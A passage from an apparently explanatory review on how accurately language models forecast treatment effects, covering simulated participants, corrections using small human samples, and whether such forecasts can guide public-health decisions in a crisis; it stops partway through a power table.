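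In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Spotify researchers Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) found the opposite error, an underestimate. They used randomized headline tests that the news site Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. In 417 of the tests, one headline was a question and the other was not. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini to predict the share of readers who would click on each headline, and averaged ten answers. Questions lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points, but the model predicted a drop of only 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect.

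The 39% figure describes only the effect of phrasing a headline as a question, so it doesn't show that models generally underestimate effects. It is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of very roughly 13% to 65%. Leakage is unlikely to have affected it much, because GPT-4o mini could not complete Upworthy's headlines from their first four words.

The shortfall probably arose because GPT-4o mini consistently underestimated the effect of questions. Its prompt asked for a typical reader's click rate, which may have kept every prediction close to a typical value. Persson and colleagues instead attribute the shortfall to random variation in the model's answers. But random errors that are too high as often as too low make an average difference less precise without shrinking it. They shrink an effect only when researchers use the noisy answers to fit a correction.

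Recent direct forecasts are much closer to the right size, and those of three newer models in Vivalt's economics test were only slightly too large. This may be because a model that forecasts directly can use what it has learned about how large effects usually are. Each synthetic participant sees only one condition, so simulating them doesn't involve checking whether the difference between conditions is plausible. Newer models and different studies could also explain the improvement. Researchers could separate these explanations by having one model forecast the same trials both directly and with synthetic participants.

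The type of outcome alone doesn't explain the difference. GPT-4o mini underestimated clicking, which is a behavior, but in the Swedish vaccination trial some synthetic participants greatly exaggerated effects on behavior.

Forecasts could also overstate effects if the model infers a participant's traits from the intervention, a problem that Lin and colleagues identified. In one of their experiments, simulated people read a leading statement before answering a political survey question. Suppose support for a policy is 40 percentage points higher among liberals than among conservatives, and a favorable statement raises the share of liberals among the simulated people from 50% to 60%. Average support would rise by 4 points even if the statement persuaded nobody. Including each person's politics in the profile, as Li and Ji did, should reduce this error.

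DellaVigna and Vivalt found that people also overestimate treatment effects on average. People and models both learn partly from published research, and journals may prefer large effects, so both overestimates could have the same cause. Asking experts instead of a model may therefore not remove the exaggeration.

### Why simulated people are too alike

Simulated people tend to give more similar answers than real people do. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) described the problem in GPT-3.5, and Stanford HAI's *social science moves in silico* lists it among the weaknesses of simulated participants. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites work by Bisbee and colleagues in which simulated survey answers misrepresented the variation in the population and within its subgroups.

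One reason simulated answers vary less than real ones is that a profile leaves out most of what makes people differ. Two retired nurses of the same age in Ohio can disagree about vaccines because of their families, illnesses or friends. If the traits in the profiles explain 20% of the variance in real answers, and the model gives the average answer for each profile, the standard deviation of the simulated answers will be about 45% of the real one (√0.20 ≈ 0.45).

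Forecasts also depend on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks among possible answers. At a temperature of zero, which Li and Ji used, the model nearly always gives its most probable answer. If it estimates that 60% of people with a certain profile would say yes, nearly every simulated person with that profile will say yes. Raising the temperature adds variety, but as Persson and colleagues explain, too much of it obscures the useful information.

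Too little variation can distort effects even when the model predicts the average change in opinion perfectly. Suppose support for a policy lies on a scale from 0 to 100, people vote yes if their support is above 50, and a message raises everyone's support by 4 points. The table shows how much the yes vote rises if support follows a bell curve.

| Average support before the message | Real people (SD 20) | Simulated people (SD 5) |
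|---|---|---|
| 48 | 8 pp | 31 pp |
| 30 | 5 pp | less than 0.1 pp |

Because simulated people vary too little in their opinions, a message pushes a large share of them across a threshold at once if they start close to it, but almost none if they start far away. This lack of variation can exaggerate one effect and hide another, which may partly explain why studies disagree about the direction of the error.

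Too little variation in simulated responses also makes a simulated experiment look too precise. If their standard deviation is 45% of the real one, the confidence interval is less than half as wide as it should be. Simulating more people narrows the interval further without making the forecast more accurate.

Some researchers try to restore the missing variety by giving the model detailed information about one real person, but *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* identifies five systematic distortions in such simulations.

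Some of the evidence is more favorable. *Simulating Public Opinion* (Miranda and Balbi, 2025) gave Google's Gemma 3 12B information on Americans' demographics, political attitudes and moral views. The model predicted the overall distribution of opinions more accurately than a random forest, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees, and predicted individuals' opinions about equally well. But a random forest that picks the most likely answer for each person also understates the variety of opinions, so it was probably easy to beat on the overall distribution.

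### Countries and groups

Bickley reports that GPT-4 predicted effects generally well across American demographic groups in Ashokkumar and her co-authors' archive, but was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants. Sampling noise might explain the racial gap. The average experiment had about 1,700 participants, and for a group that makes up an eighth of them, the standard error of the measured effect is nearly three times as large as it is for the whole sample. Forecasts for that group would look less accurate even if the model predicted its true effects equally well. Sampling noise is less likely to explain the party gap, because the two parties have similar numbers of supporters.

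Li and Ji's simulation allows comparisons between countries as well as groups. The table shows the first group's average error in the effects minus the second group's, in points, so a negative number means that the first group had smaller errors. The OECD's members are mostly wealthy countries.

| Comparison | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD and other countries | −1.3 | +0.1 | −2.3 |
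| Men and women | +2.1 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| High and low social status | −0.4 | +1.6 | +3.9 |
| Left and right | −1.9 | −1.2 | −9.4 |

Claude 3 Haiku's effect forecasts were clearly better for OECD countries than for other countries. There was weaker evidence of the same gap for GPT-4o mini, and none for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. If the OECD samples were larger, lower sampling noise could explain some of the gap.

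Checking individual answers would not have identified the countries where the effect forecasts were reliable. For GPT-4o mini, only three countries were among both the ten with the most accurate answers and the ten with the most accurate effect forecasts. Two random lists of ten would share between one and two countries on average.

Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite made larger errors when forecasting treatment effects for people of high status. In simulated answers, by contrast, Ratto found that models were less accurate about the opinions of people with less education or lower incomes. A health department therefore can't assume that forecasts of effects will be worst for the groups whose opinions a model misrepresents.

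Forecasts can be fairly accurate for each group and still miss the difference between groups. Suppose a reminder raises vaccination by 6 percentage points among young people and 4 points among old people, and a model predicts 5 points for both. Each forecast is off by only 1 point, but together they don't help a health department decide which group to target. Models seem to be weak at predicting such differences. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates* found that models didn't reliably capture how strongly effects varied between groups, and GPT-4 recovered fewer than half of the interactions in the 154 experiments summarized in *The AI interviewer*.

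Ratto's results suggest that a simple correction would not solve this, because models understated the differences between groups on some topics and overstated them on others. They also rarely identified which groups differed most. On some questions they erased real differences in people's access to services while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race. A department that used such a simulation to plan clinics could overlook the people who have trouble reaching one.

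### Topics and politics

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* found that forecasts were less accurate for experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Miranda and Balbi cite a similar test on 319 field experiments, in which GPT-4 did worse on studies of gender and studies in non-Western settings.

The result for norms seems to conflict with Li and Ji's finding that models did relatively well on messages about norms. This may be because those messages told participants what other people were doing. Forecasting a field experiment in a village may require prior information about the local norm, including who enforces it and what happens to people who break it. Forecasts about masks or vaccination might therefore improve if the prompt included survey data on what local people do and approve of.

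How closely models agree with people on moral questions can depend on the exact wording. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings became significantly less similar to human ratings, by amounts that varied between models. The study measured ratings, not treatment effects, but it suggests that a model's success on well-known material may not carry over to a newly written message.

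A political slant in simulated answers distorts the estimated treatment effect only if the slant differs between the two conditions, because an equal error in both cancels out.

In Li and Ji's results, all three models had larger effect errors for people on the right, especially Claude 3 Haiku. But in the American archive GPT-4 was more accurate for Republicans, so the evidence doesn't show a general disadvantage for conservatives. The clearest sign of slant is in the economic findings that Lee and colleagues collected. Most models were more accurate there when the evidence favored government intervention, so they would tend to make interventions look better than they are.

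### Errors that rescaling can and cannot fix

Multiplying every forecast by the same positive number corrects a consistent exaggeration, but it can't change the forecasts' order or signs. For example, if a model forecasts a benefit from three messages whose true effects are +4, +2 and −3 percentage points, the forecast for the third will still be positive after rescaling.

| | Message A | Message B | Message C |
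|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | +4 | +2 | −3 |
| Forecast | +8 | +4 | +6 |
| Forecast, rescaled by 0.19 | +1.5 | +0.8 | +1.1 |

Multiplying the forecasts by 0.19 minimizes their squared error, but the harmful message C still ranks above the helpful message B. The rescaled forecasts have only 14% less squared error than a forecast of no effect.

In general, the lowest squared error that rescaling can achieve, as a share of the no-effect forecast's error, is

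1 − (sum of forecast × effect)² / (sum of forecast² × sum of effect²)

This share depends only on how well the forecasts' signs and relative sizes match the real effects, not on how exaggerated the forecasts are.

A correction factor learned from one kind of study can also make forecasts of another kind worse. GPT-4o mini's headline forecast was 39% of the true effect, so it needed to be about 2.6 times as large. Multiplying it by 0.56, the factor from GPT-4's forecasts of survey experiments, would instead reduce it to 22% of the true effect.

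Persson and colleagues tried more elaborate corrections, learned from thousands of Upworthy headlines with known click rates. Each correction predicted the real click rate from the model's forecast and a few other facts, such as the headline's length.

| Forecast | Predicted effect of a question (pp) | Share of the measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, uncorrected | −0.045 | 39% |
| Corrected by linear regression | −0.056 | 48% |
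| Corrected by gradient boosting | −0.072 | 62% |
| Corrected by random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

In Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, the two machine learning methods still missed about a third of the effect. The paper describes them as recovering the effect because the remaining gap was within sampling error. But their standard errors were nearly twice as large as the linear estimate's, which makes a gap of any given size harder to detect. The data are compatible with a full correction but don't establish one.

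Some forecasts have the wrong sign. GPT-4o predicted that a payment in Ghana would reduce vaccination, but the payment increased it, and some of the effects that Li and Ji simulated also had the wrong direction. Multiplying forecasts by a negative factor would reverse every sign, including the correct ones. Researchers would need to know which forecasts have the wrong sign to fix only those, and they can't identify those from a model's past average error.

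## How can a small human sample correct the forecasts?

Multiplying every forecast by a fixed number works only if a model's errors on new studies resemble its errors on past ones. It is safer to measure the error in the study at hand. Researchers collect real outcomes from a small random sample, compare them with the model's predictions for the same people, and correct the forecast by the difference. Statisticians have called this prediction-powered inference since 2023, but survey researchers used similar corrections long before then. Ludwig and colleagues recommend the same approach when researchers use a model to measure economic concepts from text.

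### Subtracting the model's error

Suppose a health department wants to know how many of the 10,000 people on a register will get vaccinated. It follows up another 500 people drawn at random from the same population.

1. The model predicts each of the 10,000 people's chance of getting vaccinated. The average is 60%.
2. It does the same for the 500, and the average is 58%. Only 43% of them get vaccinated, so the model was 15 percentage points (pp) too high.
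3. The department subtracts this error from the first average.

corrected estimate = 60 − (58 − 43) = 45%

The same sum can be written as 43 + (60 − 58), which starts from the 43% observed among real people and uses the model only to help judge whether those 500 are typical. The model's average prediction for them was 2 points lower than for everyone else, which suggests the sample happened to include slightly too many reluctant people, so the estimate rises by 2 points.

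The estimate stays valid even if the model is poor. If the model had been 40 points too high for everyone, the extra error would have appeared in both averages and canceled out. Because the sample of 500 was chosen at random, the gap between the two averages is zero on average over many possible samples. A useless model therefore adds noise to the estimate but doesn't bias it.

The noise can still do harm, so most versions of the method give the model's adjustment a weight:

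corrected estimate = 43 + weight × (60 − 58)

A weight of 1 gives 45%, a weight of 0.5 gives 44%, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. Researchers choose the weight based on how strongly predictions correlate with outcomes among the 500 people whose outcomes are known. If r is that correlation and many more people have predictions than known outcomes, the best weight makes the estimate about as precise as one from a human sample 1/(1 − r²) times as large.

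| Correlation between predictions and outcomes | Change in variance, weight of 1 | Change in variance, best weight | Extra participants this is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +80% | −1% | 1% |
| 0.36 | +28% | −13% | 15% |
| 0.50 | 0% | −25% | 33% |
| 0.70 | −40% | −49% | 96% |

The column for a weight of 1 assumes that predictions vary as much as outcomes do. Under that assumption, subtracting the full error gives a less precise answer than ignoring the model if the correlation between predictions and outcomes is below 0.5.

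The correlation in this table is across people and measures whether people with higher predicted chances of getting vaccinated are more likely to do so. GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 in the survey experiments was across treatment effects, so it can't be used here.

### Correcting a treatment effect

To estimate a treatment effect, researchers correct each group separately and take the difference. The next table adds a group that receives a reminder.

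| | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction for the 10,000 | 60% | 75% |
| Average prediction for people followed up | 58% | 74% |
| Actual rate among people followed up | 43% | 48% |
| Corrected rate | 45% | 49% |

The model predicted that the reminder would raise vaccination by 15 pp. Among the people followed up, the rise was 5 pp, and the corrected effect is 4 pp. The corrected effect would still be 4 pp if the model had added 20 pp to every prediction for the reminder group, because the method discards the model's forecast of the effect and keeps only its information about which people are more likely to get vaccinated. The method suits the models in the Swedish vaccination trial, which predicted individuals moderately well but missed the effect of the payment.

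*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains how a trial can use this method without recruiting extra people. The model predicts how each participant would respond to each condition, so the control group also provides predictions for the treatment, and vice versa. Researchers can then include the predictions in an ordinary regression, which sets their weight automatically.

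Arbour and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4 on two experiments with 600 people each. Both compared asking people to opt in with asking them to opt out, one for organ donation and the other for green energy.

| Method | Organ donation: effect (pp) | Change in variance | Green energy: effect (pp) | Change in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers only | 4.4 | | 24.7 | |
| Predictions fill in each person's missing answer | −27.8 | −49% | −19.6 | −13% |
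| Full correction (weight of 1) | 7.2 | +36% | 26.9 | +8% |
| Regression that includes the prediction | 4.4 | −2% | 24.7 | −14% |

Filling in the missing answers with predictions reversed the sign of both effects while making the estimates look more precise. The regression made both estimates slightly more precise without changing them. The gains in precision differed because GPT-5.4's predictions correlated at only 0.13 with the answers about organ donation, compared with 0.37 for green energy.

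### How much precision have researchers gained?

Batistoni and colleagues used 1,657 people in the Swedish trial to correct predictions for another 4,972. The gains were equivalent to having 0% to 15% more participants. GPT-4o, without further training, gained 6% to 11%. Its predicted vaccination rates were off by 10 to 16 percentage points, but the correction still helped because the model had some ability to rank people by how likely they were to get vaccinated. The correlation between its predictions and actual vaccination reached 0.36, which would have been equivalent to 15% more participants if there had been many more people to predict.

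The largest gain was equivalent to adding about 250 participants, and it came from a model tuned on the pilot. But the pilot used the outcomes of another 1,657 people, and adding them to the human sample would have doubled its size. Researchers can avoid this waste by training the model on one part of the sample, predicting the rest, and then swapping the parts.

A simple regression on the four questions about vaccine attitudes gained 9% to 15%, within 3 points of the best language model for every treatment. Most of the gain therefore came from asking people those questions.

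The predictions also have to be probabilities. When Batistoni and colleagues replaced each probability with a simulated yes or no, the pilot-tuned models' average gain fell from 10% to 2%. Someone with a 70% chance and someone with a 40% chance may both get a simulated "yes", which hides the difference between them.

In Ghana, the researchers found no detectable gain from any model. Their human sample came from 45 whole villages. Spreading the same number of people over 134 villages would have helped far more, reducing the standard error by 31% to 41%, about as much as following up 2.7 times as many people in whole villages.

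Arbour and colleagues also found that adjusting for ordinary data often reduces variance more than adjusting for a language model's predictions. In a test of a new search ranking on an online platform, adjusting for the predictions reduced the variance by 1.3%, while adjusting for each user's value of the same outcome before the test reduced it by 15.5%. Using both reduced it by 16.4%.

Gains can be larger when the sample is too small to train a conventional model. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models*, combined predictions from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B. In survey experiments cut down to 75 people, this method needed up to 20% fewer participants than a standard analysis for the same precision. In their larger samples of up to 200 people, the reduction in variance over conventional adjustment leveled off at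 2% to 3%.

### Where text gives the model an advantage

Language models may add more when participants' records include text, such as essays or clinical notes, that a regression can't use directly. Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026) tested this with GPT-4o mini in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*. Their first case was a trial that made randomly chosen scientific papers free to read and then counted citations. The model compared pairs of abstracts, predicting which paper would be cited more and rating which was better on ten qualities such as writing. For 393 papers in the journal *Science*, using these judgments improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more papers would have, and cost about $23.

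The other two cases had no text. The model's judgments did not help in a study of whether 1,003 defendants would be arrested again. In a trial of an algebra course, they helped as much as adding 3% more participants would have. That trial already had each student's score on an earlier test, which left little for the model to add.

The citation result needs some caution because the papers dated from 2007, and GPT-4o mini may have learned which ones became famous. This leakage can overstate the model's forecasting ability and also bias the estimated effect. If free access made a paper famous and the model's prediction reflects that fame, adjusting for the prediction would remove part of the effect being measured. Lowe and colleagues found that the ten quality judgments helped more than the direct citation forecasts, which suggests that memorization was not the main source of the gain.

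*Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (Ruan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes CALM (Causal Analysis leveraging Language Models), a method for trials that include text data. A language model predicts each participant's outcome from their traits and written answers. CALM then removes the part of the prediction that the ordinary traits already explain and weights the remainder by how well it tracks real outcomes. The weight can differ between treatments and types of people, so the predictions can, for example, count heavily for young participants and very little for old ones.

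The prompt can include a few participants' real outcomes as examples. The predictions depend on which examples are used, so CALM averages the predictions over several random sets. In large samples, its estimate is at least as precise as one from a standard method that uses only participants' ordinary traits.

Ruan and colleagues tested CALM on data from BRIGHTEN, a trial of mobile apps for depression. In simulations based on the trial, CALM's estimates varied less than those of other methods. In the trial itself, it gave narrower confidence intervals and detected an effect among Hispanic women that the other methods did not. The simulations are stronger evidence, because nobody knows the true effect among Hispanic women, and searching many subgroups can turn up effects by chance.

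### Dividing a budget between people and predictions

*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) examines trials in which researchers observe outcomes for some people but have predictions for everyone. It compares the simple difference between groups with six methods that add predictions. The methods differ in whether they tune the weight given to the predictions, whether each group has its own weight, and whether the model predicts one or both conditions for each person without an observed outcome. Predicting both conditions doubles the number of predictions needed for these people, but it often improves precision because comparing two predictions for the same person cancels much of the variation between people.

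Their software also suggests how to divide a budget between human answers and predictions. In an example from the guide *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), a human answer costs $5 and a prediction costs 1 cent. With $5,000, a team could recruit 1,000 people and expect a standard error of 0.060. If it instead recruited 970 people and spent the remaining $150 on predictions for 7,500 others, the standard error would fall to 0.043, about the same as recruiting 1,900 people without using predictions.

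That example is optimistic because its simulated predictions correlate with the outcomes at about 0.64 and 0.77, roughly twice what GPT-4o achieved in Sweden. At a correlation of 0.36, even unlimited predictions would make a sample of 1,000 people only as precise as one of about 1,150.

### How many people is a model's knowledge worth?

Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, measure a language model's knowledge by its equivalent sample size, the smallest number of human observations with which a conventional statistical model could match the language model's accuracy. They measured GPT-4's error on American household survey data released after its training cutoff, then trained conventional models on larger and larger samples until those models' error was as low as GPT-4's.

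| Outcome | Equivalent sample size of GPT-4 (95% lower bound) |
|---|---|
| Owning a home | 590 to 676 |
| Drinking alcohol | 41 to 59 |
| Hourly wage | 17 to 20 |
| Smoking | 1 |

Each range covers two conventional models, and the true values could be higher. For homeownership, GPT-4's general knowledge was as useful as a survey of several hundred people, but for smoking, Gao and colleagues could not show that it was more useful than data from one person. A health agency therefore can't assume that a model with useful knowledge of one behavior has useful knowledge of another.

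These figures are for predicting people's behavior, not how an intervention changes it. Gao and colleagues propose a version for treatment effects but have not estimated it. Vivalt's economics test provides enough data to roughly calculate a related quantity, the size of trial that would estimate an average effect as accurately as the model's forecast. GPT-6 Astra's typical error, corrected for noise, was 0.12 standard deviations (SD). A trial that randomly assigns n people, half to each condition, has a standard error of 2/√n SD, so it would need about 280 people to be as accurate. By the same measure, always forecasting no effect was as accurate as a trial of about 100 people.

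A team could average such a forecast with the result of its own 280-person trial. If the two errors were independent, the average would typically be as accurate as a trial of 560 people, a much larger gain than the 15% in Sweden. But the team would lose the protection of prediction-powered inference, because a badly wrong forecast would make the average inaccurate too.

### Why the trial is still necessary

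The correction is valid only if the people with known outcomes represent everyone else. In the first example, the model was 15 points too high among the 500. If those 500 people had all come from one city and the model was only 5 points too high elsewhere, the true rate among the 10,000 would be 55%, not the corrected 45%.

Correcting forecasts with outcomes from other interventions doesn't provide the same guarantee. After Spotify fitted a linear correction to past headline tests, the corrected forecast still missed the effect on real readers by 3.8 standard errors.

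The time saved can also be small. With a gain of 15%, a trial needs about 870 people instead of 1,000. If it enrolls 100 people a day and checks each person's vaccination record 30 days later, it finishes after about 39 days instead of 40.

For a national lockdown, researchers can measure the model's error under the lockdown but not without it, so they can correct only one of the two forecasts used to estimate the lockdown's effect.

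## Are the forecasts good enough for decisions in a crisis?

A health agency facing a new outbreak has to choose measures before anyone can run a trial, so it usually relies on the judgment of whichever experts it can reach quickly. A language model can forecast the effects of dozens of measures in an afternoon at little cost. Its forecasts could therefore be useful even with large errors, provided the experts' errors are at least as large.

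For survey experiments, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. Pooling takes time, so an agency in a hurry may have only two or three opinions to average. An agency could recruit good forecasters before an emergency. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that a panel of motivated repeat forecasters was more accurate than other people, and they identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did especially well. But they studied forecasts of planned research projects, which don't show how accurate the same people would be about a new disease if they had only a day to answer.

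### What a forecast adds when choosing among ten measures

Ashokkumar and her co-authors surveyed 460 social scientists about how they would probably use a model's forecasts and what risks they saw. The team also used its archives of experiments to assess three uses: pilot testing, choosing interventions, and identifying published effects that need replication. The first and third uses lead to studies of real people, which can expose a bad forecast, but an intervention chosen from a forecast may go straight into use.

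Bickley notes that researchers run pilots partly to refine an intervention and partly to judge whether its effect is large enough to justify a bigger study. GPT-4 overestimated effects by a factor of about two, so it is better suited to refining an intervention than to judging the size of its effect.

Suppose an agency has ten measures that cost the same, and it adopts the one with the highest forecast. If the forecasts and true effects are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and they rise together along a straight line), then on average

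gain over a random pick = adjusted correlation × 1.54 × SD of the true effects

If forecasts for ten measures follow a bell curve, the highest is on average 1.54 standard deviations (SD) above the mean. The true effect of that measure is likely to be closer to average, because part of the high forecast is error. Its expected distance above the mean true effect, in SDs of the true effects, is 1.54 times the correlation between forecasts and true effects.

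The table shows this gain at GPT-4's adjusted correlations for field megastudies (0.33) and survey megastudies (0.61), alongside the gain from testing some of the measures on people first. The comparison assumes the tests are large enough to identify the best measure among those tested.

| How the agency chooses | Gain at a correlation of 0.33 (SD) | Gain at a correlation of 0.61 (SD) |
|---|---|---|
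| Adopt the model's first choice | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Test three random measures and adopt the best | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Test the model's top three and adopt the best | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Test all ten and adopt the best | 1.5 | 1.5 |

At the field correlation, testing three random measures and using the best works better than using the model's first choice untested. Testing the model's top three works better still, and gets about three quarters of the gain from testing all ten. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and 2 million people receive the chosen reminder, the model's untested first choice would produce about 10,000 more vaccinations than a random reminder, and the best of its top three, as identified by testing, would produce about 23,000 more.

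Because model forecasts take little effort to produce, an agency can also consider more options. The best of a hundred measures would be expected to be about 2.5 SD above average, compared with 1.54 SD for the best of ten. If forecasts and actual effects have a correlation of 0.33, the expected gain from choosing the measure with the highest forecast rises from 0.5 to 0.8 SD. This assumes the other ninety measures are as good and as varied as the first ten, and ninety rewordings of the same reminder would probably vary much less.

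### Deciding whether to act at all

A correct ranking of interventions is not enough when a government can also choose to do nothing. Suppose that closing restaurants for four weeks would cost a country $300 million, and that its government values each prevented hospital admission at $100,000. The closure is worthwhile if it prevents more than 3,000 admissions. A model forecasts 5,000, so the government goes ahead. If the model exaggerates as much as GPT-4 did in survey experiments, the true number is 2,800, and the closure costs more than it is worth even if the model correctly ranked it above every other intervention.

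Errors of this kind mostly make interventions look more effective than they are. Simulated survey experiments tend to overstate effects, and the models in Lee and colleagues' economics benchmark rarely predicted "no significant effect" when that was the result. A government that acted whenever such a forecast passed its threshold would intervene too often. The recent direct forecasts in Vivalt's economics test exaggerated effects much less, but hardly any were about compulsory measures.

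### How crisis measures differ from the tested ones

Most of the tested interventions were messages, modest incentives and programs that people could decline. A closure also changes the behavior of people who would have declined, and its effect depends on fines, exemptions and how strictly the police enforce the rules. People may also adapt in ways that no trial of a message would reveal, such as by crowding into bars just before an announced closure.

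Governments also tend to impose several measures at once. Ten possible measures can form 1,023 packages, and adding up the separate effects can give the wrong total. Suppose a mask rule for shops would cut infections by 20% on its own, and closing the shops would cut them by 30%. Doing both would still cut infections by only 30%, because nobody would be in the shops to wear a mask. This interaction is easy to see, but GPT-4 missed more than half of the interactions in the experiments that *The AI interviewer* summarizes.

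Records of past epidemics may not fill the gap. Memon and colleagues point out that methods for estimating the effects of past policies work poorly when several policies overlap and when outcomes appear only after a delay. A model trained on these studies would also learn their uncertainties and mistakes.

Experts also had no trials of national lockdowns to learn from in early 2020, so a measure's novelty is a reason to distrust any forecast of its effect, whether it comes from an expert or a model. But experts can ask a police chief how a rule will be enforced or a school principal which parents can stay home, while a model has that information only if someone puts it in the prompt.

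### Shared errors and convincing explanations

If many governments consult the same model, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 50 states each have a 20% chance of wrongly deciding to close schools. If they decide independently, about ten will get it wrong. If all 50 follow one model, there is a 20% chance that every state gets it wrong. The expected number of mistakes is ten either way, but when the shared model is wrong, no state keeps its schools open, so researchers have no comparison that could show the closures were unnecessary.

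Running the model again won't help much, since GPT-6 Astra gave nearly identical forecasts each time in Vivalt's test. Consulting several simulated experts may be no better. Bickley warns about AI versions of Delphi panels, in which experts give estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own. Agreement among simulated experts can hide a real disagreement that officials need to know about.

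Agencies could reduce the risk by using models from different companies and adding human forecasts, which improved accuracy in the survey experiments. But adding forecasters without checking their skill can make a group less accurate. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared forecasting bots with professional forecasters in a tournament run by the forecasting website Metaculus. A team of the top ten bots nearly matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question. An agency would therefore have to identify good forecasters before an emergency began.

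A fluent explanation can also make a forecast seem more reliable than it is. Bickley cites Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett, who call this danger "illusions of understanding". A model's explanation of why a curfew will cut infections by 30% can be just as persuasive if the true figure is 5%.

EpiWorld, a system that Memon and colleagues built to recommend epidemic measures, leaves the final decision to people. The language model writes out its reasoning, and experts approve or reject each proposal. Fixed rules also limit what the model can propose, including a check that measures are proportionate and an official order of priority for vaccines. These rules can block an extreme proposal, but they don't make the forecast for a permitted one more accurate. Experts could guard against a wrong forecast by writing down their own estimate before they read the model's, and by checking how its earlier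 forecasts for similar measures turned out.

### Forecasting events is a different skill

Language models have become very good at forecasting events. Wilson reports that in the summer 2026 tournament, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the top ten bots by an average of only 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In the summer tournament, four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

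The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports a similar result on a separate benchmark, which compares models with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

These results are a good reason to use models for questions such as how many hospital beds a city will need next week, but they don't show that models can predict the effects of a policy. Typical questions in the spring tournament were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by a certain date. Forecasters can answer such questions well from recent trends and news, but if a measure hasn't been tried, there is no trend in its effects to extrapolate.

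A forecaster can predict events extremely well while knowing nothing about the effects of policies. Suppose weekly deaths across a set of regions have a standard deviation of 100 for reasons unrelated to policy, and differences in policy add independent variation with a standard deviation of 10. A forecaster who understood everything except the effects of policy would account for 100² / (100² + 10²), or 99%, of the variation. Their score in a forecasting tournament would barely suffer, even though they had ignored the only part of the variation that the government controls.

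Economists made this kind of mistake when they forecast the results of an experiment on honesty. Researchers handed strangers "lost" wallets containing randomly varied amounts of money and recorded how often the strangers returned them.

| Money in the wallet | Economists' forecast | Actual return rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 39% |
| $13 | 69% | 57% |
| $94 | 66% | 66% |

The economists' forecast of the return rate for wallets with $94 was exactly right. But they expected the money to lower the return rate by 3 percentage points, and it raised the rate by 27. If the researchers had tested only the $94 wallets, the economists would have looked very accurate.

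### How public health researchers use language models

Few studies of language models in public health try to forecast the effects of interventions. *Large Language Models at Population Scale*, by Tang, Wang and colleagues, reviews 192 papers from 2023 to early 2026. More than half are about monitoring disease or about health communication and misinformation. Eighteen are about epidemic forecasting and another 18 are about interventions. Only three of the intervention papers used language models mainly to simulate what might happen. The others mostly used them to communicate with patients and health workers or to extract information from text.

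Disease monitoring is also closer to routine use. Tang and colleagues describe hospitals that are starting to move from pilots to regular use of language models to detect infections. They also describe a system that predicted COVID-19 surges about a week before official reports. An earlier warning could improve decisions even without a forecast of a policy's effect, because an agency can use the extra week to test three messages instead of guessing. However, about 81% of the papers used only English-language data, so agencies working in other languages have much less evidence that such a system would work.

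### Which decisions can rely on which evidence?

Choosing which messages to test requires the least evidence. The agency needs to know that the model ranks similar messages better than chance, and the megastudies provide some support for that. If the model ranks them badly, the test still shows which of the chosen messages work, and the main loss is that a better message may go untested. Someone should still check every message for obvious harm before real people see it.

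A prior is a starting estimate with a stated uncertainty, which researchers later combine with new data. Taking that uncertainty from a language model simulation is risky. Cummins (2026) notes in *Study planning is better served by Monte Carlo simulation than AI-generated participants* that generating more answers reduces only the sampling error in a simulated effect, not the gap between the model and real people.

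To use a simulation as a prior, an agency needs a record of the model's past errors on similar interventions, because the standard error from the number of simulated people doesn't include the model's own error. Suppose a simulation of 10,000 people forecasts, after rescaling, that a reminder will raise vaccination by 9 pp. With vaccination rates near 40%, the standard error from the number of simulated people is about 1 pp. A trial with 1,000 real people in each group then finds a rise of 1 pp, with a standard error of 2.2 pp. If the agency weights the two results by those standard errors, the simulation has 83% of the weight and the combined estimate is 7.6 pp. But GPT-4's typical error in the survey archive was 5.3 pp even after rescaling. If the agency uses that figure instead of 1 pp, the simulation has about 15% of the weight and the combined estimate is 2.2 pp. The simulation's weight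 should be a little higher than that, because part of the 5.3 pp is noise in the experiments, but the 7.6 pp estimate is clearly wrong.

Researchers normally choose a trial's sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting the effect they expect. The table shows the chance of detection for three sample sizes, assuming that 40% of people would get vaccinated without the reminder and using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

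| People in each group | True effect of 2.5 pp | True effect of 5 pp | True effect of 10 pp |
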